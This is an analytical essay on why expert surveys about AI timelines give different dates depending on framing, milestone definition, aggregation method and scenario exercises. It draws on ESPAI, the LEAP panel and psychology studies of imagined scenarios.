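People estimating an unfamiliar number often stay close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. The years printed on the form could have this effect, and its direction should depend on the milestone. Researchers expect a laundry-folding robot within ten years, so printing 10, 20 and 50 years should make the timeline later. For FAOL, respondents who gave years had a median of 70 years for a 50% chance. The printed years are all earlier than that and should make the timeline earlier, but the respondents who saw them had later timelines here too. The gap was smaller than for HLMI (50 years against 40), so anchoring may contribute something. A surveyor could test this by printing 5, 10 and 20 years on some forms and 20, 40 and 80 on others.

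Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly across the intervals offered, does not explain the framing effect either. The three years on the HLMI form divide the future into four intervals, so equal shares would mean 25% by year 10, 50% by year 20 and 75% by year 40. The actual medians are all lower. A lean toward equal shares would therefore have made the fixed-years timeline earlier than respondents' evidence warranted, which would make the framing effect even harder to explain.

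Perhaps people who are unsure of a probability retreat toward 50%. Suppose that the years in the fixed-probabilities answers show what researchers really think, and that when they have to supply probabilities they give their real view a weight of 0.6 and 50% a weight of 0.4:

| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the answers in years | 24% | 50% | 81% |
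| The same curve pulled toward 50% | 34% | 50% | 69% |
| Actual median probabilities | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The pull toward 50% accounts for part of the drop at 40 years. But it raises the probability at 10 years, where the real answers fell, and doesn't change the probability at 20 years, where the real answers fell by 20 points. This is true whatever weight the pull is given, because it never changes the year in which the probability reaches 50%, so something else must have moved that year in the real answers.

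The discrepancy may come from the respondents who give years. Asked when a milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, they may instead give the year in which they most expect it. For a milestone with a long tail of late dates, that year is too early. On the stretched curve that roughly fits the fixed-years answers, the most likely time for HLMI is 17 years away, but the chance does not reach 50% until year 40. A respondent who confused the two would therefore give a number close to the 20 years that the group asked for years gave. However, the same curve reaches 10% in year 10 and 90% only after about 105 years, whereas that group's answers for those probabilities were 5 and 50 years. The confusion would have to affect all three answers, perhaps because people choose the expected date first and arrange the other two around it. The survey's wording also makes the mistake less likely, since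 it describes 50% as "an even chance".

A request for a year may also lead people to take arrival for granted. If a respondent thinks there is a chance c that HLMI will never come, but answers as if it certainly will, then her answers describe

P(arrival by t, given that it arrives at all) = F(t) / (1 − c).

With c = 40%, the fixed-years medians of 10%, 30% and 50% become 17%, 50% and 83%, which is close to the top row of the table above. One hint in favour of this idea is that hardly anyone answered "never", although anyone who saw a 40% chance of "never" should have given that answer when asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 90%. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the average answer for a 90% chance in Adamczewski's table is about 457,000 years, so probably fewer than one respondent in 200 said that the chance would never reach 90%.

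But 40% is a lot, and the idea does not work for the retail salesperson milestone. Half of the respondents who gave probabilities put that milestone at 90% or more by 2073, leaving at most a 10% chance that it would never arrive. Ignoring that 10% would raise a 50% chance by 2043 to 56%, which seems too small a change to explain the large gap between the groups. A surveyor could settle the matter for HLMI by asking respondents how likely the milestone is ever to be reached.

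Misreading is another possible explanation. A respondent who believes that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first ten years, 20% in the next ten and 20% in the twenty after that should answer 10%, 30% and 50%. If he thinks the question asks about each period separately, he will write 10%, 20% and 20% and appear to have a later timeline. In 2023, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell over time, and Grace and colleagues removed those answers. They would not have caught a misreading that produced rising numbers. Answers to the salesperson question suggest that few people made this mistake, though. More than a quarter of the respondents wrote 100% for 2073, which on the mistaken reading would leave no probability for the earlier periods.

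### Other experiments that turn the question around

AI Impacts wrote that it had "not seen this bias elsewhere", but the paper on ESPAI's 2016 round states that the forecasting literature had already documented differences between the two framings. Both may be right, because experiments can show that switching between the framings changes the answers without showing the same change that ESPAI found.

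*To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes, but Give Me 5 Minutes and I Will Read Four* (Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, 2011) reports an experiment in which people expected to work faster when the question fixed the time than when it fixed the amount of work. Fixing the time has the opposite effect in ESPAI, where it makes researchers expect slower progress. The parallel is loose, since a probability is not an amount of work done, and people have far more experience of their own reading than of the arrival of new technologies. Still, the experiment shows that fixing the time does not always make people cautious.

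Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, studied a change closer to ESPAI's. They asked some people to produce an interval that would contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability, and others to judge the probability that a given interval contained it. The people who produced intervals were much more overconfident because their intervals were too narrow. Giving years for 10% and 90% resembles producing an interval, while giving probabilities for set years resembles judging one. This would explain why the curve from the answers in years is steeper.

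Overconfident intervals would not explain why the whole curve comes sooner. If Ana draws her interval too tightly around a 50% year of 2063, her 90% year moves earlier but her 10% year moves later. In the HLMI answers, the 10% and 50% years both moved earlier. A pull toward 50% fails as an explanation for much the same reason, because it also changes how steep the curve is without moving its centre.

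There is good evidence for the effect but no good explanation of it, so anyone who uses the results can't be sure which timeline to correct. It would be the earlier one if people who give years take arrival for granted, or the later one if the years on the form distract people who give probabilities.

### What the published year depends on

Grace and colleagues average the two framings with equal weight, in effect treating them as equally trustworthy. For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities answers alone would put the 50% year at about 2040, and the fixed-years answers alone would put it at about 2057. Any weighting of the two gives a year in between, such as the published 2047, so the choice of weights can move the estimate by up to 17 years.

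Averaging also widens the range of likely dates. The combined curve starts to rise with the earlier curve and levels off only with the later one, so it shows more uncertainty than a typical respondent in either group expressed. Adamczewski points out that some of the disagreement among experts comes from the framings, so one could fairly say that expert opinion on these questions is unstable instead of saying that experts disagree. He still prefers to combine the answers, because people need a usable result. He adds that earlier analyses kept HLMI and FAOL separate but merged the two framings, so anyone who objects to combining different questions should object to that too.

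The method of averaging matters too. Suppose three experts give these probabilities for a milestone:

| Arrival by | Ana | Ben | Carla | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 60% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| 2080 | 98% | 90% | 40% | 76% | 90% |

A single optimist raises the mean probability well above the median in 2040, and a single sceptic keeps it well below the median in 2080. Adamczewski found the same pattern in all six milestones he plotted. The median reaches low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities earlier, so it makes the experts as a group look more certain about the timing.

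The 50% years for HLMI and FAOL each hardly change when Adamczewski switches from the mean to the median. His headline year, 2073, is much later than 2047 mainly because he pools the two milestones. The switch has more effect on the rest of the curve. With the mean, HLMI rises from 20% in 2031 to 80% in 2110, a span of 79 years. His pooled median curve goes from 20% to 80% in only 55 years, from 2048 to 2103, even though it covers two milestones. He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and says he chose it because it gives the same result whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years.

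Averaging the years themselves doesn't work because a few answers are enormous. For a 50% chance of HLMI, the mean was 1,310 years and the median was 20.

Some forecasters recommend using the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply this method directly to ESPAI because many respondents give probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can force the average to 0% or 100%.

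He could apply it after replacing the extreme values with milder ones. To get a result similar to the ordinary mean, he had to raise every probability below roughly 10% to 10% and lower every probability above roughly 90% to 90%. He considers this severe, since the survey asks for the years when the chance reaches 10% and 90%. Under the published method, a researcher who is almost certain that HLMI will not arrive by 2040 therefore has little more influence on the probability for that year than one who gives it a 10% chance.

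## Surveys that change the milestone or the condition

In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers who gave probabilities for HLMI put the 50% point 17 years later than researchers who gave dates. The difference between asking about tasks and asking about occupations was about four times as large. The combined 50% year was 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, even though the organisers had randomly split respondents between the two questions.

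### Does "every task" include every job?

Both definitions require machines to be better and cheaper than human workers. For HLMI, machines must be able to "accomplish every task", and for FAOL, it must be possible to build machines that "carry out the task" in any occupation. The FAOL definition describes an occupation as a task, so HLMI, read literally, requires machines that can do every occupation. HLMI also covers tasks that nobody does for a living, and it requires the machines to exist, while FAOL requires only that someone could build them. Both differences make HLMI harder to reach, so if anything it should come later.

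A respondent could avoid this conclusion by reading "task" narrowly, as a piece of work that someone has already specified, such as reading one X-ray. A radiologist also decides which scans to repeat, notices when a referral makes no sense and is responsible for the result. Someone who reads "task" this way could consistently expect machines to master every task decades before they can replace a radiologist. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable. Still, noticing a bad referral is part of the job, so "every task" ought to include it.

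### The gap in four rounds

The figures below for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. Those for the December 2024 round, published in September 2026, come from Portfolio.

| Round | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, FAOL | Gap | Wait for FAOL ÷ wait for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
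| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap in years has nearly halved since 2022, but the ratio hasn't shrunk. Researchers in 2024 still expected FAOL to take about four times as long as HLMI. According to Portfolio, the survey team could not explain why the gap is so large, though they thought the definitions and wording might account for part of it.

The FAOL date is less reliable than the HLMI date. Only 97 people forecast FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022, compared with 259 and 461 for HLMI. Adamczewski also found that the 2023 respondents were polarised. In one large cluster of their fitted curves, the probability of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 is near zero, and in another it is near 100%. Few respondents are therefore close to an average of 50%, and the date when the average reaches 50% can move by decades if a modest share of them switch from one cluster to the other. When Adamczewski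 recalculated the average curve, it did not reach 80% until 2843.

The gap is just as clear in the answers before anyone fits a curve to them. For 20 years ahead, the median probability was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Among respondents who gave years, the medians were:

| Chance of arrival | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| FAOL | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years |
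| Difference | 35 years | 50 years | 50 years |

Asking for probabilities instead of dates roughly doubled the estimated wait for HLMI at the points that can be compared. Asking about occupations, by contrast, seems to add several decades at every point. A good explanation of the gap should account for an added delay rather than a proportional one.

### Testing the explanations

The two questions differed in several ways, so the survey cannot isolate the cause, but the answers make some explanations less likely than others.

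Only the HLMI question assumed undisturbed science, so perhaps the FAOL respondents expected a disruption. If the two milestones are the same event, the rules of probability require that

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(no disruption by t) × P(HLMI by t, given no disruption).

Dividing the FAOL answer by the HLMI answer therefore gives the highest chance that science continues undisturbed consistent with both answers. The averages are usable here because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a few extreme answers cannot dominate them.

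| Within | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of HLMI | 18% | 35% | 55% |
| Average probability of FAOL | 6% | 12% | 25% |
| Highest chance of no disruption | 33% | 35% | 45% |

A respondent with these average views would have to think there was at least a two-in-three chance of something seriously disrupting science within ten years. Few AI researchers are likely to believe that. The FAOL question did not mention disruption, so its respondents would also have had to think of it themselves. The condition may explain a small part of the gap, but hardly most of it.

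Grace and colleagues also suggest that people think of physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. The survey offers a clue about this, because it asked the FAOL respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and media with 39. Healthcare involves skilled manual work, but most of the work in the other categories is mental. If respondents saw robot dexterity as the main obstacle, one would expect more of them to have named plumbers or electricians.

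Questions that use the word "profession" do not always produce late dates either. In an older survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, with the same condition about disruption. The median year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was 2040. Carrying out most professions is much easier than carrying out all of them, so the comparison is little evidence of how respondents would have dated the last few.

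### Examples that come before the question

Before the FAOL respondents forecast full automation, they gave forecasts for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named the occupation they expected to be automated last and forecast that too. Under support theory, these questions should make their forecasts for full automation later, because each occupation is a reason full automation might not have happened by a given date.

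Such a delay may not be an error. Respondents to the 2023 survey put the 50% point for machines solving a famous open problem in mathematics 27 years away, and for routinely proving publishable theorems 22 years away. They put HLMI, which covers every task, about 24 years away. HLMI might not require solving open problems, since human workers have not solved them either. But a milestone that requires every task should come noticeably later than the hardest single task, unless machines master the hard tasks at almost the same time. The HLMI respondents may not have had the hardest tasks in mind. If so, asking them to name one would have improved their answers.

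The FAOL forecasts seem to follow the forecasts for the last occupation. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of respondents who gave years, after trimming the most extreme ones. The wait for a 50% chance of FAOL shortened by about 38 years and the wait for the last occupation by about 32, while the wait for HLMI shortened by only 12. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 13 to 62 years for FAOL and 5 to 59 for the last occupation. Coherent forecasts would also be linked, because full automation cannot arrive before the last occupation is automated. Even so, a respondent's FAOL answer may depend heavily on which job comes to mind.

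Other ESPAI questions give mixed evidence on how easily examples and details sway AI researchers. The 2023 survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for some respondents it added work on bias to the list of examples. The two groups gave nearly the same answers (p = 0.56). Wording made more difference in a question about extinction. One group estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and another estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome. The median was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second, and the means were 16.2% and 19.4%. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first. This closely parallels the finding that a diplomatic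 quarrel seemed more likely when an invasion was added, and these respondents know the subject well.

Examples can have a far larger effect on people without that expertise. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

### Feasible or in use?

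The gap would also make sense if respondents took FAOL to require adoption, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, and adoption would add a delay to every point on the curve, much like the pattern in the raw answers. Grace and colleagues base this suggestion partly on their experience testing the questions, when, as Grace describes it, people take the survey while talking aloud about what they think each question means.

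But if misreading accounts for the whole gap, respondents expect employers to keep hiring people for some 35 to 50 years after machines can do the same work better and more cheaply. That is possible for some occupations, but it is a long delay given employers' incentive to switch.

An experiment could separate these explanations by varying three features of the question independently: the word "task" or "occupation", the condition about disruption, and the examples that come first. With two options for each, there would be eight versions. In 2023, 2,488 people answered either the HLMI or the FAOL question, enough for about 311 per version. A random half of each group could also answer a follow-up question about adoption.

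| Explanation | Change to the survey | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| People read "task" narrowly | Change only that word | The gap remains |
| The examples delay FAOL | Ask about four tasks and the hardest task before HLMI | HLMI moves later |
| People expect disruption | Add the condition to FAOL | FAOL moves earlier |
| People forecast adoption | Ask for feasibility and adoption side by side | FAOL moves earlier |

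The results would show why the dates differ but not which is closer to the truth, since a respondent who misreads the question can still give an accurate date by luck.

### One date or two

Adamczewski recommends pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers because he regards the questions as two framings of one question. He also expects most people to remember a single headline figure whatever the survey team does, and if the team publishes two, readers can pick the one that suits their preconceptions. He resamples the smaller set of FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight in his pooled curve.

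The pooled curve doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed, so he also reports the range of individual views. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048, when the pooled curve reaches 20%, and from 25% to 100% for 2103, when it reaches 80%. He has only "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement.

There are good reasons to doubt the pooled 50% year of 2073. If respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as different events, it is a forecast of neither. Pooling also mixes answers that assume science continues undisturbed with answers that don't. Adamczewski replies that earlier analyses already merged answers given as dates with answers given as probabilities. But those answers described the same event by construction, whereas nobody has established that respondents took "every task" and "every occupation" to mean the same thing. Publishing separate dates for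 HLMI and FAOL takes one more sentence and lets readers see how unstable the answer is.

His worry about selective citation has some support, though. He looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This is a small sample, but readers who learned about the survey from these articles would mostly have seen only the earlier HLMI date.

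The press has done the same. The PYMNTS headline *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives only one of the two dates. Even AI Impacts led its announcement, *2022 AI expert survey results*, with the expected time until HLMI, while admitting that it was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL data. It summarized the 2023 round in a more balanced way, noting that the two questions had "as always" received very different answers.

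Sarma and colleagues report 2047 as the survey's finding and mention the 69-year gap only later, as a limitation of surveys in general. They also misdescribe the gap by defining HLMI as doing most human professions as well as a typical person, which is the older definition from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The gap in ESPAI is puzzling because its HLMI definition already requires every task, whereas a long delay between "most professions" and "all occupations" would be unsurprising.

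### Three scenarios and nothing slower

Surveyors can also change the milestone through the options they offer. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel answer a new survey every month, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The question about 2030 offered them three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid progress. On average, they expected 28% of the panel to choose slow and 23% to choose rapid, which leaves about 49% for moderate. The institute mistakenly published these shares as probabilities, and critics also objected to the scenarios themselves.

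Even the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress. AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can plan and book a family holiday, and make a three-minute song that listeners rate as highly as one from a major record label. Robots in some homes can unload a dishwasher, although slowly and with occasional help. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* argued that such a world has AGI or something close to it, and that the lowest option should have been one in which progress nearly stops. It added that users of the forecasting website Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect such household robots until mid-2032.

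One of the institute's researchers replied, in a personal capacity, that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, so a panelist who expects stagnation can choose "slow". The researcher added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range of outcomes. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The researcher did agree that the report should have included the words "best matching" when presenting the results.

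This reply shows that a coherent panelist could answer the question, but not whether the options influenced the answers. If panelists lean toward dividing probability equally among the options, the number of options affects their answers. Suppose they give their own forecast a weight of 0.6 and the equal share a weight of 0.4. An answer of 23% for "rapid" then reflects a forecast of about 16%, since 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 33% = 23%. Adding a fourth option for little or no progress would lower the equal share to 25% and the answer to about 20%, even if nobody changed their mind about rapid progress. These weights are invented, and measuring the real effect would require a second version of the question. The researcher said that LEAP was running framing tests and would publish more about them.

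Another commenter pointed out that panelists disagree about what AI can do already, which extra options would not solve. Someone who thinks AI has already reached the slow scenario will see it as five years of stagnation, while someone who thinks current systems fall well short of it will see it as real progress. Two panelists can therefore expect the same amount of progress and still choose different scenarios. Describing progress relative to an agreed list of current abilities would remove some of this confusion.

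### Forecasts that depend on an assumption

Adding a condition can change an estimate a great deal without the forecaster making an error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. The estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' figure, since 18% is lower than the experts' original 20%. The superforecasters' two answers are consistent if they give those scenarios a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%.

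Trouble starts when people quote the conditional answer without its condition. Suppose a surveyor asks a panel of experts how likely AGI is to arrive before 2100 and, assuming that it does, when. The median answer to the first question is 80%, and the median year in answer to the second is 2050. Together these invented answers imply

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

The experts' unconditional 50% year is therefore later than 2050. It is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The two answers do not give that year, but if the remaining 50% of the conditional probability were spread evenly between 2050 and 2100, it would be around 2062. In that case, a reader who saw only "experts expect AGI by 2050" would get a timeline about 12 years too early.

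Even the 40% is approximate, because multiplying two medians does not generally give the median of the products. Suppose the panel had three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Carla | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The first two medians are again 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panel's median probability of AGI by 2050 is only 20%. With other answers, the product could be too low instead. To avoid this error, the surveyor would have to multiply each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

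## Experiments in which forecasters imagine scenarios

Surveyors who add a scenario to a question ask forecasters to picture how a condition comes about as well as to assume it. Psychologists have studied the effect of imagining events since the 1970s, mostly with students and mostly using events more immediate than a technology milestone. People who imagine an outcome usually come to think it more likely, although some scenarios leave their estimates unchanged or lower them.

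### Imagining who wins an election

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked some of 97 undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a match that rewards the best teams, but the two groups' predictions of the team's season record did not differ.

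Imagining a win gave the students no new facts about either candidate. Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory made better forecasts, but only because they happened to get the right instruction.

Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome they had imagined, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem more likely because people build causal links to it. Carroll's result suggests that imagining the event is enough to make it seem more likely. He attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

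Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found the same effect for personal events in 1982. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes their experiments. People asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television. About 47% later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only heard about the service's benefits, so the effect went beyond answers on a rating scale. But homeowners decide for themselves whether to subscribe, so imagining having cable could help bring it about, whereas a researcher who forecasts the progress of a whole field has little control over the outcome.

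Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in 1991 and proposed a common cause. In his account, any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. They see the problem in terms of the hypothesis, interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it. These effects partly persist after the task ends. Suppose Ben has to explain how a robot became able to fold any kind of laundry by 2035. He remembers a company's demonstration video and treats it as an early sign of success. After the task, he still counts the video as evidence, though he might otherwise have dismissed it as staged.

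Probability theory offers a way to tell such an effect from learning. If Ana is about to think through a scenario and doesn't yet know what she will conclude, her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

P(milestone) = Σ P(conclusion i) × P(milestone, given conclusion i).

A forecaster who can foresee that an exercise will raise her estimate should raise it now. When an exercise moves nearly everyone's estimates in the same direction, something was wrong with them either before or after it. Such an exercise might correct a shared oversight, but Carroll's probably did not, because the direction of the change depended on which candidate he had told the students to imagine winning.

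### Pictures that fail or get ignored

Sherman and colleagues tested the effect of imagining an event that is hard to picture. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others were given symptoms that were harder to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, while those who struggled to imagine the obscure ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

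If this carries over to technology, the same exercise could move estimates for two milestones in opposite directions. Most people can picture a robot folding a shirt, but far fewer can picture a machine that does every task better than any human worker. An expert who tries and fails to picture that machine may conclude that it is a long way off. Difficulty in imagining something is somewhat informative when it comes from a real technical obstacle, but not when the forecaster has little practice at writing stories.

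People can also imagine an outcome in detail and then disregard it. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked 81 students to describe how they would complete an assignment due within three weeks. They randomly assigned each student to write a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario. The students said when they would finish if the scenario came true, and then when they thought they would really finish. The researchers later telephoned to ask when they had finished. The averages, in days before the deadline, were:

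| | Realistic | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the scenario came true | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 late |
| Final prediction | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Actual completion | 0.3 | 0.5 late | 0.1 |
| Plausibility of the scenario, by its writer (0 to 10) | 8.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |

Students in the worst-case group described an average of almost six problems each, compared with about 0.5 in the realistic group. Yet the final predictions of the three groups did not differ significantly. Two-thirds of the students finished later than they had predicted, and 20% missed the deadline, though none had expected to.

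Under support theory, students who had just listed six obstacles should have predicted a later finish. Listing them had no effect, perhaps because the students found their own worst cases hard to believe. Newby-Clark and colleagues tested this explanation in a later experiment by varying how plausible the scenarios were. Plausibility changed how much an optimistic scenario influenced predictions, but people disregarded pessimistic scenarios whether they were plausible or not. People did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting someone else's completion time. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to ignore pessimistic scenarios about their own plans.

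Most AI researchers who forecast a milestone are predicting other people's work, so a story about delays should have some effect on their forecasts. An engineer forecasting her own laboratory's product is more like the students. If she fears the milestone, though, she could be motivated to predict a later date.

Buehler and colleagues had some success in an earlier attempt to correct such optimism. They asked people when they usually finished similar tasks, then had them describe how the present task could end at that usual time. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the scenario or the reminder of past performance helped. If it was the reminder, the result would be a success for the outside view, and the scenario would have served only to make the usual finishing time believable.

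### Political experts imagine the end of Canada

The most detailed evidence on experts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about 20 years scoring political specialists' predictions. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he tested a method that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story for each, including its causes. Tetlock had his experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy.

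The stories about Canada became more specific. In one, Quebec secedes and then the rest of the country breaks up, with the isolated eastern provinces clinging to Ontario while Alberta considers joining the United States. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for Canada's possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, and the average expert's added up to 158% afterwards.

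Exactly one outcome in a complete set will happen, so the correct probabilities add up to 100%. The experts' probabilities after the exercise were therefore 58 percentage points too high in total, although the probability of any single outcome could still have been too low. Unlike the conflicts between survey framings, this inconsistency shows whether the estimates were too high or too low overall.

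In a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, published under the same title as the book, LeCompte reports that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and that more detail made it worse. The effect was also larger for specialists in the region than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's term for well-informed people whose expertise lay elsewhere.

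Tetlock used Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain most things by one big theory and "foxes" for those who draw on many ideas and readily criticize their own. Foxes were the more accurate forecasters in the rest of the study, in both the short and the long term. But in the scenario exercises they raised their probabilities more than hedgehogs did, and foxes who specialized in the topic raised them most. Econlib's explanation is that hedgehogs scoffed at odd hypotheticals and so never took them seriously enough to be misled. Specialist foxes tend to consider each scenario seriously and know enough about the topic to make it convincing.

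Tetlock then pointed out the inconsistency to his experts. Hedgehogs tended to go back to their original probabilities. Foxes tended to keep the proportions they had reached during the exercise and scale them down. Both methods restore a total of 100%, but they can give quite different forecasts. Here is an invented expert on Canada:

| Outcome | Before | After imagining | After scaling down |
|---|---|---|---|
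| Canada stays together | 60% | 65% | 41% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest holds together | 25% | 50% | 32% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest breaks up | 15% | 43% | 27% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Scaling the forecast down makes it consistent but doesn't remove the influence of the stories. The expert, who originally gave a break-up a 40% chance, now thinks it more likely than not. Canada stayed together, so the original forecast was the most accurate. Its Brier score over the three outcomes (lower is better) is 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the inflated forecast and 0.17 for the scaled-down one.

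Tetlock's actual results pointed the same way. According to Econlib, the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and accuracy fell. LeCompte is more cautious and calls the evidence limited, rightly, because two countries supply few independent outcomes. If Quebec had seceded, an exercise that raised forecasters' estimates of secession would have appeared to improve their accuracy. But LeCompte's review also reports that experts across the whole study gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. An exercise that raises such forecasters' estimates of change would normally make them less accurate.

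Experts tend to remember their past forecasts as better than they were. Tetlock found that imagining how events might have turned out differently moved their recollections partway back towards their actual forecasts. But imagining alternative histories also led experts, again mostly foxes, to give probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

Imagining scenarios could also inflate the estimates in a survey about one milestone without anyone noticing. Tetlock could see that the probabilities added up to 158% only because he asked about a complete set of outcomes. A surveyor who has experts write stories about AGI arriving by 2035, and then asks only for the probability that it does, has no total to check. The surveyor could instead ask a random half of the experts, after the same exercise, for the probability that AGI will not have arrived by 2035. If the two halves' average answers add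 up to more than 100%, the exercise has inflated the estimates. Some forecasting trainers have since taught people both to generate more futures and to check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes do not add up to more than 100%.

### Several scenarios at once

Consultants recommend using several scenarios partly to prevent any single story from dominating. Two early experiments produced conflicting results on how scenarios affect confidence. In Paul Schoemaker's 1993 study, business students gave ranges for quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and they widened the ranges after working with scenarios. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 study, psychology undergraduates made five-decade forecasts of quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group.

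Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that, across the literature, confidence fell when people wrote their own alternative scenarios and rose when researchers gave them the scenarios. They guessed that people find their own stories more plausible and relevant. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two other differences that might matter: Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew the subject better. There are too few studies to separate these explanations.

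There is even less evidence on accuracy. Newby-Clark and colleagues list one study in which alternative scenarios improved predictions (by Buehler and colleagues), one in which they made them worse, and two, including Schoemaker's, in which they made no difference.

Phadnis and colleagues ran three field experiments at one-day workshops where American transport agencies asked executives, planners and other specialists to help choose investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. Before the workshop, each expert filled in a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were in their answer. The researchers then assigned each expert at random, within each type of organisation, to one of three or four scenarios. The expert read the scenario, watched a video about it, discussed what it would mean for transport, rated the investments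 for that future and then filled in the questionnaire again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, heard how the other groups had voted and filled in the questionnaire a third time.

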